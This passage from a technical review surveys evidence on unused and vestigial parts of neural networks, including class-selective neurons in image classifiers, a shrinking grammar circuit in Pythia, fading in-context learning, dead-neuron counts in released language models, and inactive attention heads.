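Aurora's advantage over Muon grew as Dewulf and colleagues made the MLP layers wider relative to the residual stream. This would be expected if Muon leaves more neurons dead in taller matrices, but they compared only the loss at each width, not the number of dead neurons. A more direct test would be to use Muon to train a narrower model with only as many MLP neurons as stay alive in the wide one. If the two models reached the same loss, the dead neurons would have used memory and computation without reducing accuracy. Any further gain from Aurora would then have to come from putting those neurons to use or from better updates to the neurons that were already working.

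## Neurons that mattered early in training and later did not

No experiment has shown whether the nearly unused neurons in the addition networks ever helped lower the loss. Image-classifier neurons that respond mainly to one class of image are better candidates for vestiges, because researchers have tested them throughout training.

### Measuring class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, used a selectivity index to measure how strongly a neuron favors one class:

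SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + ε).

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, μ_rest is its average activation on all other classes, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero if the neuron is dead. A neuron whose average activation is 0.9 on pictures of goldfish and 0.3 on everything else has an index of (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

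The index is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how strong the responses are. A neuron with averages of 0.009 and 0.003 also scores 0.5, although it may contribute almost nothing to the output.

Several earlier studies had found that ablating the most class-selective neurons in a trained classifier did little harm and sometimes raised accuracy. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why training produces such neurons. They trained ten copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, for 90 epochs on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The network's layers form four successive modules, numbered 4 to 7. Each layer outputs a set of channels, each of which responds to one pattern anywhere in the image, and Ranadive and colleagues treated each channel as a neuron.

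Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first fifth of the first epoch. It stayed high in module 7, ending at about 0.7. In modules 4 to 6 it fell over the next three to five epochs, settling at about 0.4 in module 6 and between 0.2 and 0.3 in modules 4 and 5. A neuron with a selectivity of 0.7 responds on average nearly six times as strongly to its favorite class as to the other classes, compared with less than twice as strongly at 0.25.

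Weight decay alone would not explain the fall in selectivity, because shrinking all of a neuron's responses by the same factor leaves its selectivity index unchanged. Decay is fast enough, since with the settings of these runs, including momentum, it halves an unsupported weight in about 7,000 steps, or 1.4 epochs. But the gradient must also have changed what the neurons respond to, which means that much of the early selectivity was overwritten rather than left behind.

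The selectivity that remained at epoch 90 may be vestigial. If the learning rate stayed at its starting value for 30 epochs, as in the usual recipe, weight decay had time to halve a weight about 20 times if the gradient did not maintain it. The remaining selectivity should therefore be in neurons that the gradient did maintain, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the class they respond to most, or in neurons whose weights had shrunk almost to zero but which still counted fully in the average selectivity. Weighting each neuron's selectivity index by its contribution to the output would help distinguish these cases.

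### Ablation at successive epochs

To find out when selective neurons mattered, Ranadive and colleagues took checkpoints from different epochs and set more and more of a module's channels to zero, starting with the most selective. They then repeated this with the channels in random order. They rescaled the accuracies to make epochs comparable and summed them along each curve. A low total means accuracy collapsed after few removals.

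In modules 4 and 6, removing the selective neurons did the most damage in the first few epochs and less later. The trend was weak in module 5. Removing random neurons did about the same amount of damage throughout training.

However, removing random neurons did more damage than removing selective ones at every epoch in all three modules. The selective neurons went from somewhat less important than the others to much less important, which is a weaker result than a change from useful to useless. In module 7, by contrast, whose output leads directly to the classification, selective neurons mattered more than others throughout training.

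The comparison also does not follow individual neurons. The most selective neurons at epoch 1 may not be the most selective at epoch 90, because a neuron can lose its selectivity for a class while another becomes selective. A stricter test would choose the most selective neurons at epoch 1, confirm that removing them at that point harms the network, and then remove the same neurons from the finished network.

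### Suppressing selectivity from epoch 0 or epoch 5

Ablation shows how much a network relies on its neurons at a given moment, but not whether it needed to develop them. For that question, Ranadive and colleagues used a method introduced by Leavitt and Morcos, which adds selectivity to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × (average selectivity).

A negative α penalizes selectivity. At α = −20, an average selectivity index of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, which is close to the loss from guessing at random among 1,000 classes (ln 1000 ≈ 6.9). Ranadive and colleagues applied this penalty only to modules 4 to 6 and trained five networks for each condition.

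| Penalty (α = −20) | Result |
|---|---|
| From epoch 0 onward | Training and validation accuracy clearly below normal, with no recovery in 60 epochs |
| From epoch 5 onward | Almost the same accuracy as without a penalty |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3 or 4 onward | Similar to no penalty |
| During the first four epochs only | Normal accuracy again by epoch 20 |

Starting the penalty early did more harm when the penalty was stronger. An early start made little difference at α = −1, was somewhat harmful at −5, and was much more harmful at −10 and −20. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs also lowered accuracy.

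In the last row of the table, networks that were held back for four epochs caught up once the penalty was removed. Missing the early rise in selectivity delayed them but did no permanent damage, and they may have gone through their selective phase late. This supports a weaker claim than Ranadive and colleagues' conclusion that early selectivity is essential to successful training.

The network also stops needing selectivity sooner than the ablation results suggest. A penalty that starts at epoch 1, when selectivity is still high, does no lasting harm. The two results are compatible because a network can adjust its other weights while it trains under a penalty but has no chance to adjust to ablation.

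Ranadive and colleagues found that early and late layers represented images similarly during the first few epochs and quite differently afterwards. They suggest that selectivity might help at first because the network starts out almost linear. Early layers could then learn crude class detectors whose signals reach the output through skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. These shortcuts would become less useful as the later layers learned something better. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has tested it directly.

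The penalty may also have done harm for a reason other than the loss of class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos calculated the index separately on each training batch. A batch of 256 images drawn from 1,000 classes contains about 226 classes, and nearly 200 of those have only one image. If Ranadive and colleagues calculated it the same way, their penalty mostly discouraged neurons from responding more strongly to one image than to others. An untrained network can hardly learn anything without such differences. One could check this by using much larger batches and comparing the penalty with a version that shuffles the class labels. If the shuffled version did as much harm in the first epoch, the loss of class selectivity would not be the reason.

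Results from smaller networks raise some further doubt. In ResNet18 and ResNet34, selectivity rose early only in modules 6 and 7, but penalizing selectivity from epoch 0 still lowered accuracy.

### Smaller classifiers that did well without selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos had applied the penalty throughout training, in every layer except the output layer, and found that it did little harm. They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR10, which has ten. They trained 20 networks with different random seeds for each setting.

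| Network | Normal selectivity | Reduced to | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points (51.6% to 53.6%) |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | None detectable |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | About −2 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | About −0.5 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 point |

Penalizing selectivity in single neurons could shift it to combinations of neurons instead of reducing it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the most selective combinations. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved.

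The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both found that penalizing selectivity from the start of training does little or no harm if the penalty is mild, but can do harm if it is strong. ResNet-18 lost accuracy at penalties stronger than α = −3.5, and ResNet-50 did at −5. Both studies also found that selectivity matters more in late layers than in early ones, and that rewarding it makes networks perform worse. Ranadive and colleagues also found that the same strong penalty does almost no harm if it starts an epoch later.

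It is still unclear why ResNet20 could lose nearly all its selectivity with so little harm to its performance. One reason may be that telling ten classes apart is easy enough that a network needs no shortcuts to get started. The batches also differed. Leavitt and Morcos averaged 20 to 26 images per class in each batch, so their penalty did measure preferences for classes. They also trained for 90 or 200 epochs and tested each network at its best point, by which time it could have recovered from a slow start.

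Selectivity in the early and middle layers fits both parts of the definition of a vestige better than anything in the grokking experiments. But selectivity is a property of many neurons, not a component, and neither study shows that the neurons that are still selective in a finished network do nothing.

### A grammar circuit that keeps shrinking

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints saved during training to study how language models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". The checkpoints came from Pythia-1B and from ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M.

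Pythia-1B learned the skill early. It handled both versions of a sentence correctly in 99% of cases at step 2,000 of 143,000, and in 95% at the end of training. The circuit behind the skill kept changing long after step 2,000.

Yao and colleagues measured the circuit through the agreement gap, the difference in log probability between the right verb and the wrong one. A component's necessity is the share of the gap that disappears after ablation. In the final model, ablating one head and 18 neurons cut the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, so together they are 78% necessary. Sufficiency is how far the model's preference shifts towards the other verb when the component receives its activation from the other version of the sentence.

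The table's first row gives the approximate number of the most influential neurons needed to reach 50% on both measures at the subject noun's position. The other rows give the lower of the two measures for two attention heads that carry the information to the verb's position.

| Training step | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons needed | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
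| Head 7 in layer 15 | 49% | 51% | 43% | 25% | 9% | 4% |
| Head 7 in layer 13 | under 4% | 12% | 22% | 41% | 55% | 67% |

Most neurons in the later sets had also been in the earlier ones. All 21 neurons at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set. In eight of the ten smaller runs, the count fell from between 345 and 766 at step 2,000 to between 6 and 58 at the end, although in two of these it rose again late in training.

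The neurons that stayed in the circuit changed their connections. Early on, most of the influential neurons worked through the head in layer 15. As the head in layer 13 took over, they gradually switched to it. The leading head also changed in six of the ten smaller runs.

It is less clear what happened to the neurons that dropped out. The agreement gap stayed about the same size, so they probably contribute less to agreement than before. But the final 31 neurons account for only about half the effect, and some of the dropped neurons may still contribute to the rest. They could also now serve other functions. Yao and colleagues tested only agreement, so a neuron that now helps with French spelling would count as dropped.

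The speed of the change is evidence against passive fading. The number of neurons needed fell from 555 to 83 in 3,000 steps, but at typical pretraining settings, weight decay would shrink an unsupported weight by only about 9% in that time. Gradient updates must have reorganized the circuit, and there is no evident reason they would have left the neurons it no longer needed idle.

The old head in layer 15 is a better candidate for a vestige. Its share of the agreement effect fell from about half to 4%, so its past use is well established. Ablating it in the final model and measuring the loss on ordinary text, including rare constructions, would show whether it now does something else.

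The two remaining small runs had sudden jumps in the loss late in training, and their circuits grew again. One went from 12 neurons to 30, none of which had been among the 12. The other went from 35 to 255 and kept only one of the 35. If dropped neurons serve as a reserve, the rebuilt circuits should contain more neurons from the large early circuits than chance would predict.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the broad early version of the circuit serves as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialized one, but they do not explain why the circuit shrinks.

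### In-context learning that fades

Sometimes the skill itself disappears. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that in-context learning can appear during training and then fade while the training loss is still falling. In-context learning is the ability to work out a task from examples in the input, without any change to the weights.

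Researchers trained 12-layer transformers to classify an image of a handwritten character after seeing eight labeled examples. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorize the labels. It could also copy the label of a matching image, because the correct label was always among the eight examples. To measure copying alone, the researchers tested the networks with new labels, 0 and 1, assigned at random for each input. Accuracy on this test rose well above chance, then declined as the networks came to rely on the memorized labels.

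This is the reverse of grokking, since a general method gives way to memorization. Weight decay still favored the general method, as it does in grokking, probably because copying requires smaller weights than memorizing thousands of labels, as the efficiency theory of grokking would predict. A moderate amount seemed to prevent the fading entirely. Weight decay helped when applied to the MLP layers or to the layers that process the images, but not when applied only to the attention layers.

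Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues later traced what happens to the parts of the copying circuit in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025). They used a transformer with two attention layers, no MLP layers and only two examples per input. In its copying circuit, which is a common type, a head in the first layer passes information from each token to the next, so that each label also carries information about the image before it. A head in the second layer, called an induction head, uses this information to find the matching image's label and copy it.

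A hybrid strategy replaced copying. The network has memorized which label belongs to the character, and it finds that label among the examples and copies it, even if the label is next to the wrong image. The second layer hardly changed in the transition, but the heads in the first layer switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one.

Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining weights from different checkpoints. When they put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, in-context learning rose and fell almost as before. When they froze the first layer at some point in training, the network's behavior stopped changing. The new strategy used all of the old circuit, so no part of it was left over.

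The model still needed its first layer, which might look vestigial because a one-layer transformer can learn the hybrid strategy. Singh and colleagues found that removing the first layer's direct contribution to the output lowered accuracy only from 98.7% to 98.5%. When they cut its influence on the information that the second layer copies, accuracy fell to 59.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

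Other explanations of the fading have different implications for what remains in the network. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, model the network as a gate that chooses between a predictor based on memory and one based on context. If real networks worked this way, the predictor that the gate stopped choosing could survive intact, at least without weight decay. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied transformers trained on linear regression, which first used a general statistical method and then specialized in their training tasks. Carroll and colleagues attribute the switch to a trade-off between loss and complexity that shifts during training.

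*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that the early general solution is a simplified version of the later memorizing one, much as the first few terms of a series approximate a curve. Further training adds the missing terms. On this account, the network never had a separate general circuit that could become vestigial.

These results come from artificial tasks, but in-context learning also changes during training on ordinary text. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) found that in models similar to BERT, an early language model, the ability to infer the part of speech of entirely new words from context fell to chance after fairly few training steps. A less demanding form of in-context learning faded much more slowly.

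Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, examined attention heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples in the prompt illustrate. Many function vector heads began as induction heads and switched roles during training, but no head switched in the other direction.

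Other induction heads stayed as they were. They look like leftovers on one test but were still useful on another. Yin and Steinhardt gave the models ten examples of a task and asked for the next answer. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads lowered accuracy no more than ablating random heads did. But the same ablation made the larger models worse at using long passages of text, measured by how much lower their loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th.

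## Counts of dead neurons in released language models

Most developers release only the final weights of a language model, so outsiders cannot ablate its neurons at earlier checkpoints. They can still look for neurons that seem to do nothing. They run a large sample of text through the model, record the activation of every MLP neuron at every token, and count the neurons that never become active. The count depends on the sample and on the definition of "active", and both have varied widely between studies.

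### Dead neurons in the OPT models

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted dead neurons in OPT, a family of openly released models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Later studies usually start from this count. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is either exactly zero or active, and "inactive" needs no further definition. The sample had over 20 million tokens, including encyclopedia articles, forum posts, computer code, legal texts and medical abstracts.

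In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their remaining neurons fired less often.

Voita and colleagues attribute the pattern to the number of things each layer has to represent. Early layers deal mostly with shallow patterns, such as particular words. These are limited in number, so a wide layer can dedicate a neuron to many of them and still have neurons left over. Later layers represent far more concepts than they have neurons, so every neuron is used. The early layers contain many specialized neurons. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 that respond only to a few tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "school", "Schools" and "schooling".

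The 350-million-parameter model does not fit this explanation. It had no dead neurons, although smaller and larger models in the family did. It applies layer normalization after each attention and MLP block, while the others apply it before. All the models were trained on the same text, so the network's design must also affect how many neurons die.

Voita and colleagues add that a neuron that never fired in their sample might respond to a pattern too rare to have occurred there. They also found neurons that fired only at the first few positions of a text, which a count that skipped those positions would have recorded as dead.

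### How much silence proves

Suppose a neuron fires on a fraction p of all tokens, independently from one token to the next. The chance that it stays silent for n tokens is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

This chance falls below 5% once pn exceeds ln 20, which is about 3. So if a neuron is silent for n tokens, its firing rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. For 20 million tokens, the limit is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one token in 6.7 million.

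A neuron at that limit fires rarely, but it would still fire about 27,000 times in one pass through OPT's training corpus of 180 billion tokens. With a million tokens per training step, that is about once every seven steps. By the earlier estimate, one consistent use per thousand steps can be enough to keep a weight at an ordinary size under AdamW. A neuron that was maintained throughout training could therefore show no activity in this census.

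The limit applies to a single neuron. If every neuron in a layer fired at that rate, only 5% would have stayed silent, whereas more than 70% did in some layers. But if they all fired at a lower rate, on about 1.8 tokens in 100 million, 70% would stay silent in a sample of this size, and each would still fire about 3,200 times in the training corpus. A sample of 200 million tokens would distinguish most such neurons from dead ones, because 97% of them would fire at least once.

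Real tokens are not independent, which weakens the bound. A neuron that responds to Hungarian might fire hundreds of times in a Hungarian document and never in any other, so the number of documents matters more than the number of tokens. If the 20 million tokens came from 20,000 documents and the neuron never fired, we could conclude only that it fires in fewer than about one document in 6,700. The calculation gives no limit for neurons that respond only to a kind of text that was in the training corpus but not in the sample.

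Testing on few inputs can greatly exaggerate the number of dead neurons. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) gave the multilingual model BLOOMZ-7B the same inputs in ten languages. They called a neuron non-activated on an input if its activation at the last token was zero or lower in all ten. On a test of factual knowledge, such neurons were common for any single input, but fewer than 10% of them stayed inactive on every input. When they looked at all the tokens of an input instead of only the last, fewer than 0.8% were inactive throughout.

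### Thresholds for smooth activation functions

Most recent language models have replaced ReLU with a smooth function. Two common ones are

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z) and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)),

where z is the neuron's weighted sum and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. SiLU is also called Swish. Both functions are close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when it is large and negative. In between they dip below zero, GELU to about −0.17 and SiLU to about −0.28.

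Many models also use gated neurons, which have two sets of incoming weights. A SwiGLU neuron applies SiLU to one weighted sum, called the gate, and multiplies the result by the other sum. GeGLU neurons use GELU instead of SiLU.

A smooth activation function almost never outputs exactly zero. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a gated model with 1.5 billion parameters. With ReLU in the gate, an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer were nonzero at any one token, while with SiLU all of them were. Counting dead neurons in a SiLU model therefore requires a threshold below which an activation is treated as zero.

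In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) counted a neuron with a smooth activation function as dead if its activation stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 on all their data. They used five collections of test questions, online comments and film reviews, and examined only the first, middle and last layers of each model.

| Model | Activation function | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
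|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B and 7B | SiLU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The dead neurons were again near the input. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits, the main subject of the study, hardly changed the counts.

Singh and Sajjad suggest that SiLU explains the low counts in the last three rows. Part of the effect may come from the threshold for counting a neuron as dead. A ReLU neuron is dead if its weighted sum never rises above zero. A GELU neuron with a strongly negative sum counts as dead only if the sum stays below about −1.5, because sums between −1.5 and −0.25 give an output below −0.1. For SiLU, the sum has to stay below about −3.5. A neuron whose sum always lies between −3 and −2 would count as dead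 in OPT or Phi-2 but alive in Llama, Mistral or Qwen. The table therefore cannot show how much less often neurons fall out of use in SiLU models.

A fixed threshold can also misclassify individual neurons. A neuron that outputs −0.2 on every token counts as alive, although it only adds a constant that a bias could supply. One that never exceeds 0.05 counts as dead, although large outgoing weights, or a large second factor in a gated neuron, could give it a real effect. Replacing each neuron's output with its average and measuring the change in loss would be a better test, but it takes far more computation than a count.

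A negative activation also does not necessarily mean that a neuron is "off". *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes a neuron in the last layers of a model that reduces the presence of the word "again" in some contexts and increases it in others.

The increase comes from a negative SiLU value. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* presents this result as the first demonstration that such values can matter to how a transformer works.

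### Counts in models trained with Muon

Dewulf and colleagues looked for dead neurons in two released models trained with Muon, the optimizer that can starve some neurons of updates. They kept the weights fixed, ran text through the model for 1,000 steps, and accumulated the gradients as the optimizer would have done. A neuron counted as dead on a dataset if it met two conditions:

- its leverage, which determines the size of its Muon update, was below 1% of the average in both sets of incoming weights;
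- its typical activation (the root mean square) was below 5% of the layer's median.

The first model, Rnj-1, has 8.3 billion parameters and GeGLU neurons. Between 5,626 and 5,633 of its 524,288 neurons (about 1.1%) were dead, depending on the dataset. The dead neurons were concentrated in the early layers, and after the tenth layer their share was consistently below 0.1%.

The second, Laguna-XS.2, is a mixture-of-experts model. Every layer after the first has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large MLP, and each token passes through only a few of them. In the first layer, which has an ordinary MLP, about 2,340 of the 8,192 neurons (28.6%) were dead. The experts had few dead neurons. This fits the leverage explanation, because the experts' incoming weight matrices are wide rather than tall, and Muon gives every neuron in a wide matrix a similar update.

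The four datasets covered educational web pages, general web text, code and mathematics. More than 99% of the neurons that were dead on one dataset were dead on all four. This is good evidence that the dead neurons were not specialized for code or mathematics, since such neurons should have become active on at least one dataset.

Meeting both conditions is weaker evidence that a neuron is useless if the neuron responds to rare patterns. Suppose a neuron's output is 20 times the layer's median activation when it fires and zero otherwise. If it fires on a fraction p of tokens, its root mean square output is 20√p times the median, which is below 5% of the median if it fires on fewer than about six tokens in a million. Its gradients would be just as rare, so its leverage would probably be low too. Such a neuron could meet both conditions on all four datasets and still be useful.

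Dewulf and colleagues present these counts "merely as preliminary verification". In their own training runs they could follow a neuron's updates over time, but here they had only the finished models, without the original training data. They note that this makes it harder to tell a dead neuron from one that represents a stable feature.

The counts also don't establish that Muon caused these neurons to die. Neither Rnj-1 nor Laguna-XS.2 has a version trained with AdamW for comparison, and OPT-6.7B and Phi-2 have similar shares of dead neurons in their first layers by other criteria. The controlled training runs provide better evidence about Muon, because changing only the optimizer removed the dead neurons.

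### Neuron death during pretraining

Two studies followed neurons through pretraining. In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) trained a six-layer model with 32,768 neurons in each MLP layer, using AdamW for a million steps. They counted a neuron as in use if it fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. The table gives the share of each layer's neurons that were in use.

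| Layer | In use in the first batch | Turned off during training | Turned on during training | In use at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 83.8% | 0.05% | 13.2% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 15.6% | 1.7% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 22.5% | 2.6% | 71.0% |
| 4 | 89.0% | 20.2% | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 88.2% | 10.6% | 8.5% | 86.1% |
| 6 | 87.5% | 3.8% | 12.2% | 95.6% |

A batch of 8,192 tokens is so small that a neuron silent throughout it could still fire on one token in 2,700, so some of the neurons in the third column probably fire rarely rather than never. But the drop in the first layer is too large to dismiss, and it is in the same part of the network as the dead neurons in OPT.

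The last layer gained more active neurons than it lost. The layers below a silent neuron keep changing, and its inputs can shift until it fires again.

Wild and Anderson doubt that the usual explanation for neuron death, an unusually large update that permanently silences a neuron, accounts for their results, because few neurons turned off during the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate was highest, and many did afterwards. Their other runs give that explanation slightly more support. With a peak learning rate of 0.001, 37% of the first layer was still in use at the end, compared with 13% at 0.003. However, the share was 20% at 0.005, so it did not fall consistently as the peak learning rate rose.

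To find out whether the silent neurons mattered, they paused training at step 50,000 and listed the neurons that did not fire in the current batch, about 30% of the total. They forced those neurons to stay at zero for the remaining 950,000 steps, and accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from a normal run's. When they did the same to a random 30%, performance collapsed. The silent neurons therefore had no detectable use at step 50,000 or in later training. The nearly unused neurons in the modular addition network, by contrast, helped it learn subtraction, although in this experiment the task never changed.

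To test whether the model had been too wide, Wild and Anderson trained a new one in which each layer had only as many neurons as the first model had ended up using. If excess width explained the unused neurons, the new model should have used nearly all of its own, but it left a similar share unused. The first layer used 7,455 of 32,768 neurons (22.7%) in the original run and 1,364 of 7,455 (about 18%) in the new one. The narrower model also performed substantially worse.

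This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that early layers have dead neurons because they have more neurons than shallow patterns to detect. The narrower model's first layer had far fewer neurons to process the same text, yet most of them were still dead. Wild and Anderson suggest instead that only a fraction of random starting weights are suitable for the features a layer learns. A wide layer would then need its extra neurons at the start of training as candidates, even though most of them never become useful.

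The inputs to a layer can also determine how many neurons survive. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, trained small networks to play Pong. Each network had a first layer with fixed random weights, followed by a layer of 64 ReLU neurons. Only 3 to 6 of these 64 neurons stayed alive, but 59 to 63 did when Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen.

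This happens because the screens of Pong are mostly a constant bright background, so the layer's inputs form a tight group far from zero. A ReLU neuron fires on only one side of a boundary in input space, and a random boundary usually misses such a group entirely, which leaves the neuron on for every screen or off for every screen. No one has shown that this silences neurons in the early layers of language models, but it would be worth measuring in OPT, where moving the normalization layers coincided with the disappearance of dead neurons.

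Cetin and colleagues tracked neuron death in the ReLU version of their 1.5-billion-parameter model. To make the model faster to run, they trained it to have few active neurons at each token by adding a penalty on activation size to the loss. They counted a neuron as dead at a given training step if it was inactive on all of the roughly one million tokens in that step. At the penalty they recommend, more than 30% of the neurons were dead, and stronger penalties produced more dead neurons. The share settled after about 1,000 of the 30,000 steps.

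They also tried to revive the dead neurons by mixing a little random noise into the gate weights of each neuron that had stayed silent, after every training step. This eliminated almost all the dead neurons, but the loss barely changed (from 2.297 to 2.298). Average accuracy on seven tests rose from 46.2% to 46.6%, which could be chance. The model gained little or nothing from having nearly 50% more live neurons, perhaps because the penalty still limited activity to about 29 neurons per layer at a typical token.

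Most of the neurons that died in that model did so within about the first 1,000 steps. With the study's learning rate and a weight decay of 0.1, a neuron that died at step 1,000 would end training with weights about a quarter of their size at death, if the learning rate fell to near zero. Researchers could therefore still examine what such a neuron used to respond to.

### Whether a dead neuron was ever useful

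Counting the dead neurons in a finished model does not show which are vestigial and which never worked, since neither kind fires. Pretraining records do not settle the question either. In Wild and Anderson's model, 97% of first-layer neurons fired in the first batch, but the weights were still random then, so firing was no sign of usefulness. Most of the neurons that later stopped firing were still active 8,000 steps into training. The model had presumably learned a good deal by then, and some of these neurons may have contributed to what it learned.

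The missing experiment is to take the checkpoint at step 8,000, zero the neurons that will be silent by step 50,000, and measure the loss. If the loss rises, at least some of those neurons were useful and are now vestiges. If it does not, they were firing without effect, and the first layer never used most of its width. Pythia's public checkpoints would allow a similar test on a released model, but its neurons use GELU, so the result would depend on the threshold for counting a neuron as silent.

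## Removal tests on attention heads and layers

Dead ReLU neurons are fairly easy to count because they output exactly zero. Attention heads almost never do, so researchers usually look for unused heads by ablation. Ablation also works on whole layers, because a layer only adds its output to the residual stream and the network still runs without it.

### How an attention head becomes inactive

A head is inactive on an input if setting its output to zero there has little effect. At token position i, the head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, which hold the information it can copy from the tokens so far:

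oᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ.

The softmax function makes the attention weights a all positive and makes them add up to 1, so they can never all be zero. The output is close to zero only if most of the attention goes to tokens with small value vectors, or if the value vectors happen to cancel.

A head can be inactive because it attends mostly to tokens whose value vectors are close to zero, and usually to just one such token. In many heads this is the first token of the text, which is then called an attention sink. If a head puts 95% of its attention on a token whose value vector is exactly zero, its output can be at most 5% as long as the longest of the other value vectors. A head can also be inactive because all its value vectors are small on a given input, whatever its attention pattern.

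*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) studies how sinks form in a one-layer transformer that predicts the next character from 64 possibilities. Usually the next character depends only on the current one, but after a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), it repeats the character just before the trigger. In the trained model, the MLP layer handles the usual case and the single attention head does the copying. When the current character is a trigger, the head attends to the character it has to copy. Otherwise it attends to the start token and adds almost nothing.

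Two effects of training reinforce each other. When copying would make the prediction worse, the gradient moves attention towards a token whose small value vector does little harm. The more attention this token gets, the more its value vector disturbs predictions, so the gradient shrinks the vector further. The first token is more likely to become the sink because every later position can attend to it. When Guo and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU, which allows all the attention weights to be zero, no sinks formed.

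They found a similar process in checkpoints of OLMo-7B. In one layer, attention to the sink tokens rose quickly to more than 90% of the total, and those tokens' value vectors shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000. These measurements come from a single short prompt, but they suggest that language models learn when to keep a head inactive. Such a head keeps the weights it needs for the inputs on which it is active, so it has not lost its function.

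One head in Llama-2-7B attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia articles, and setting its output to zero hardly changes the loss. On computer code from GitHub, it attends to other tokens, and the same ablation raises the loss considerably. Anyone who tested the head only on Wikipedia articles would wrongly conclude that it was useless.

### How many heads are inactive on a given input

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for inactive heads in 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They compared six measures: the average attention to the first token, how concentrated the attention is, the length of the first token's value vector, the average length of all value vectors, the length of the head's output at the last token, and the average length of its outputs. They derived six more by dividing each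 measure by its average over the heads in the same layer.

For each input, they zeroed every head whose score crossed a threshold, so the removed heads could differ between questions. They then varied the threshold to find how many heads they could remove while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of its original level.

| Model | Heads removed, using attention to the first token | Heads removed, using the best other measure |
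|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B, a fine-tuned version | 2.1% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The most reliable measure was the average length of a head's output relative to the rest of its layer. It ranked first in eight models and in the top three in 13. Attention to the first token was unreliable in many models, particularly the OLMo ones. A head's output can be small or large whether or not it shows this sink pattern.

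Output length succeeds partly because the test sets a head's output to zero, which changes little if the output is already small. The measure would miss a head whose output is large but never varies, though such a head could be just as uninformative. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also measured the output before the last weight matrix it passes through, and that matrix could still enlarge the output.

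The 12.2% figure is probably a little high for any measure chosen in advance, because it uses whichever measure did best on each model. Six of the 14 models are fine-tuned versions of others in the set, and fine-tuning hardly changed their heads' scores, so there are fewer than 14 independent cases.

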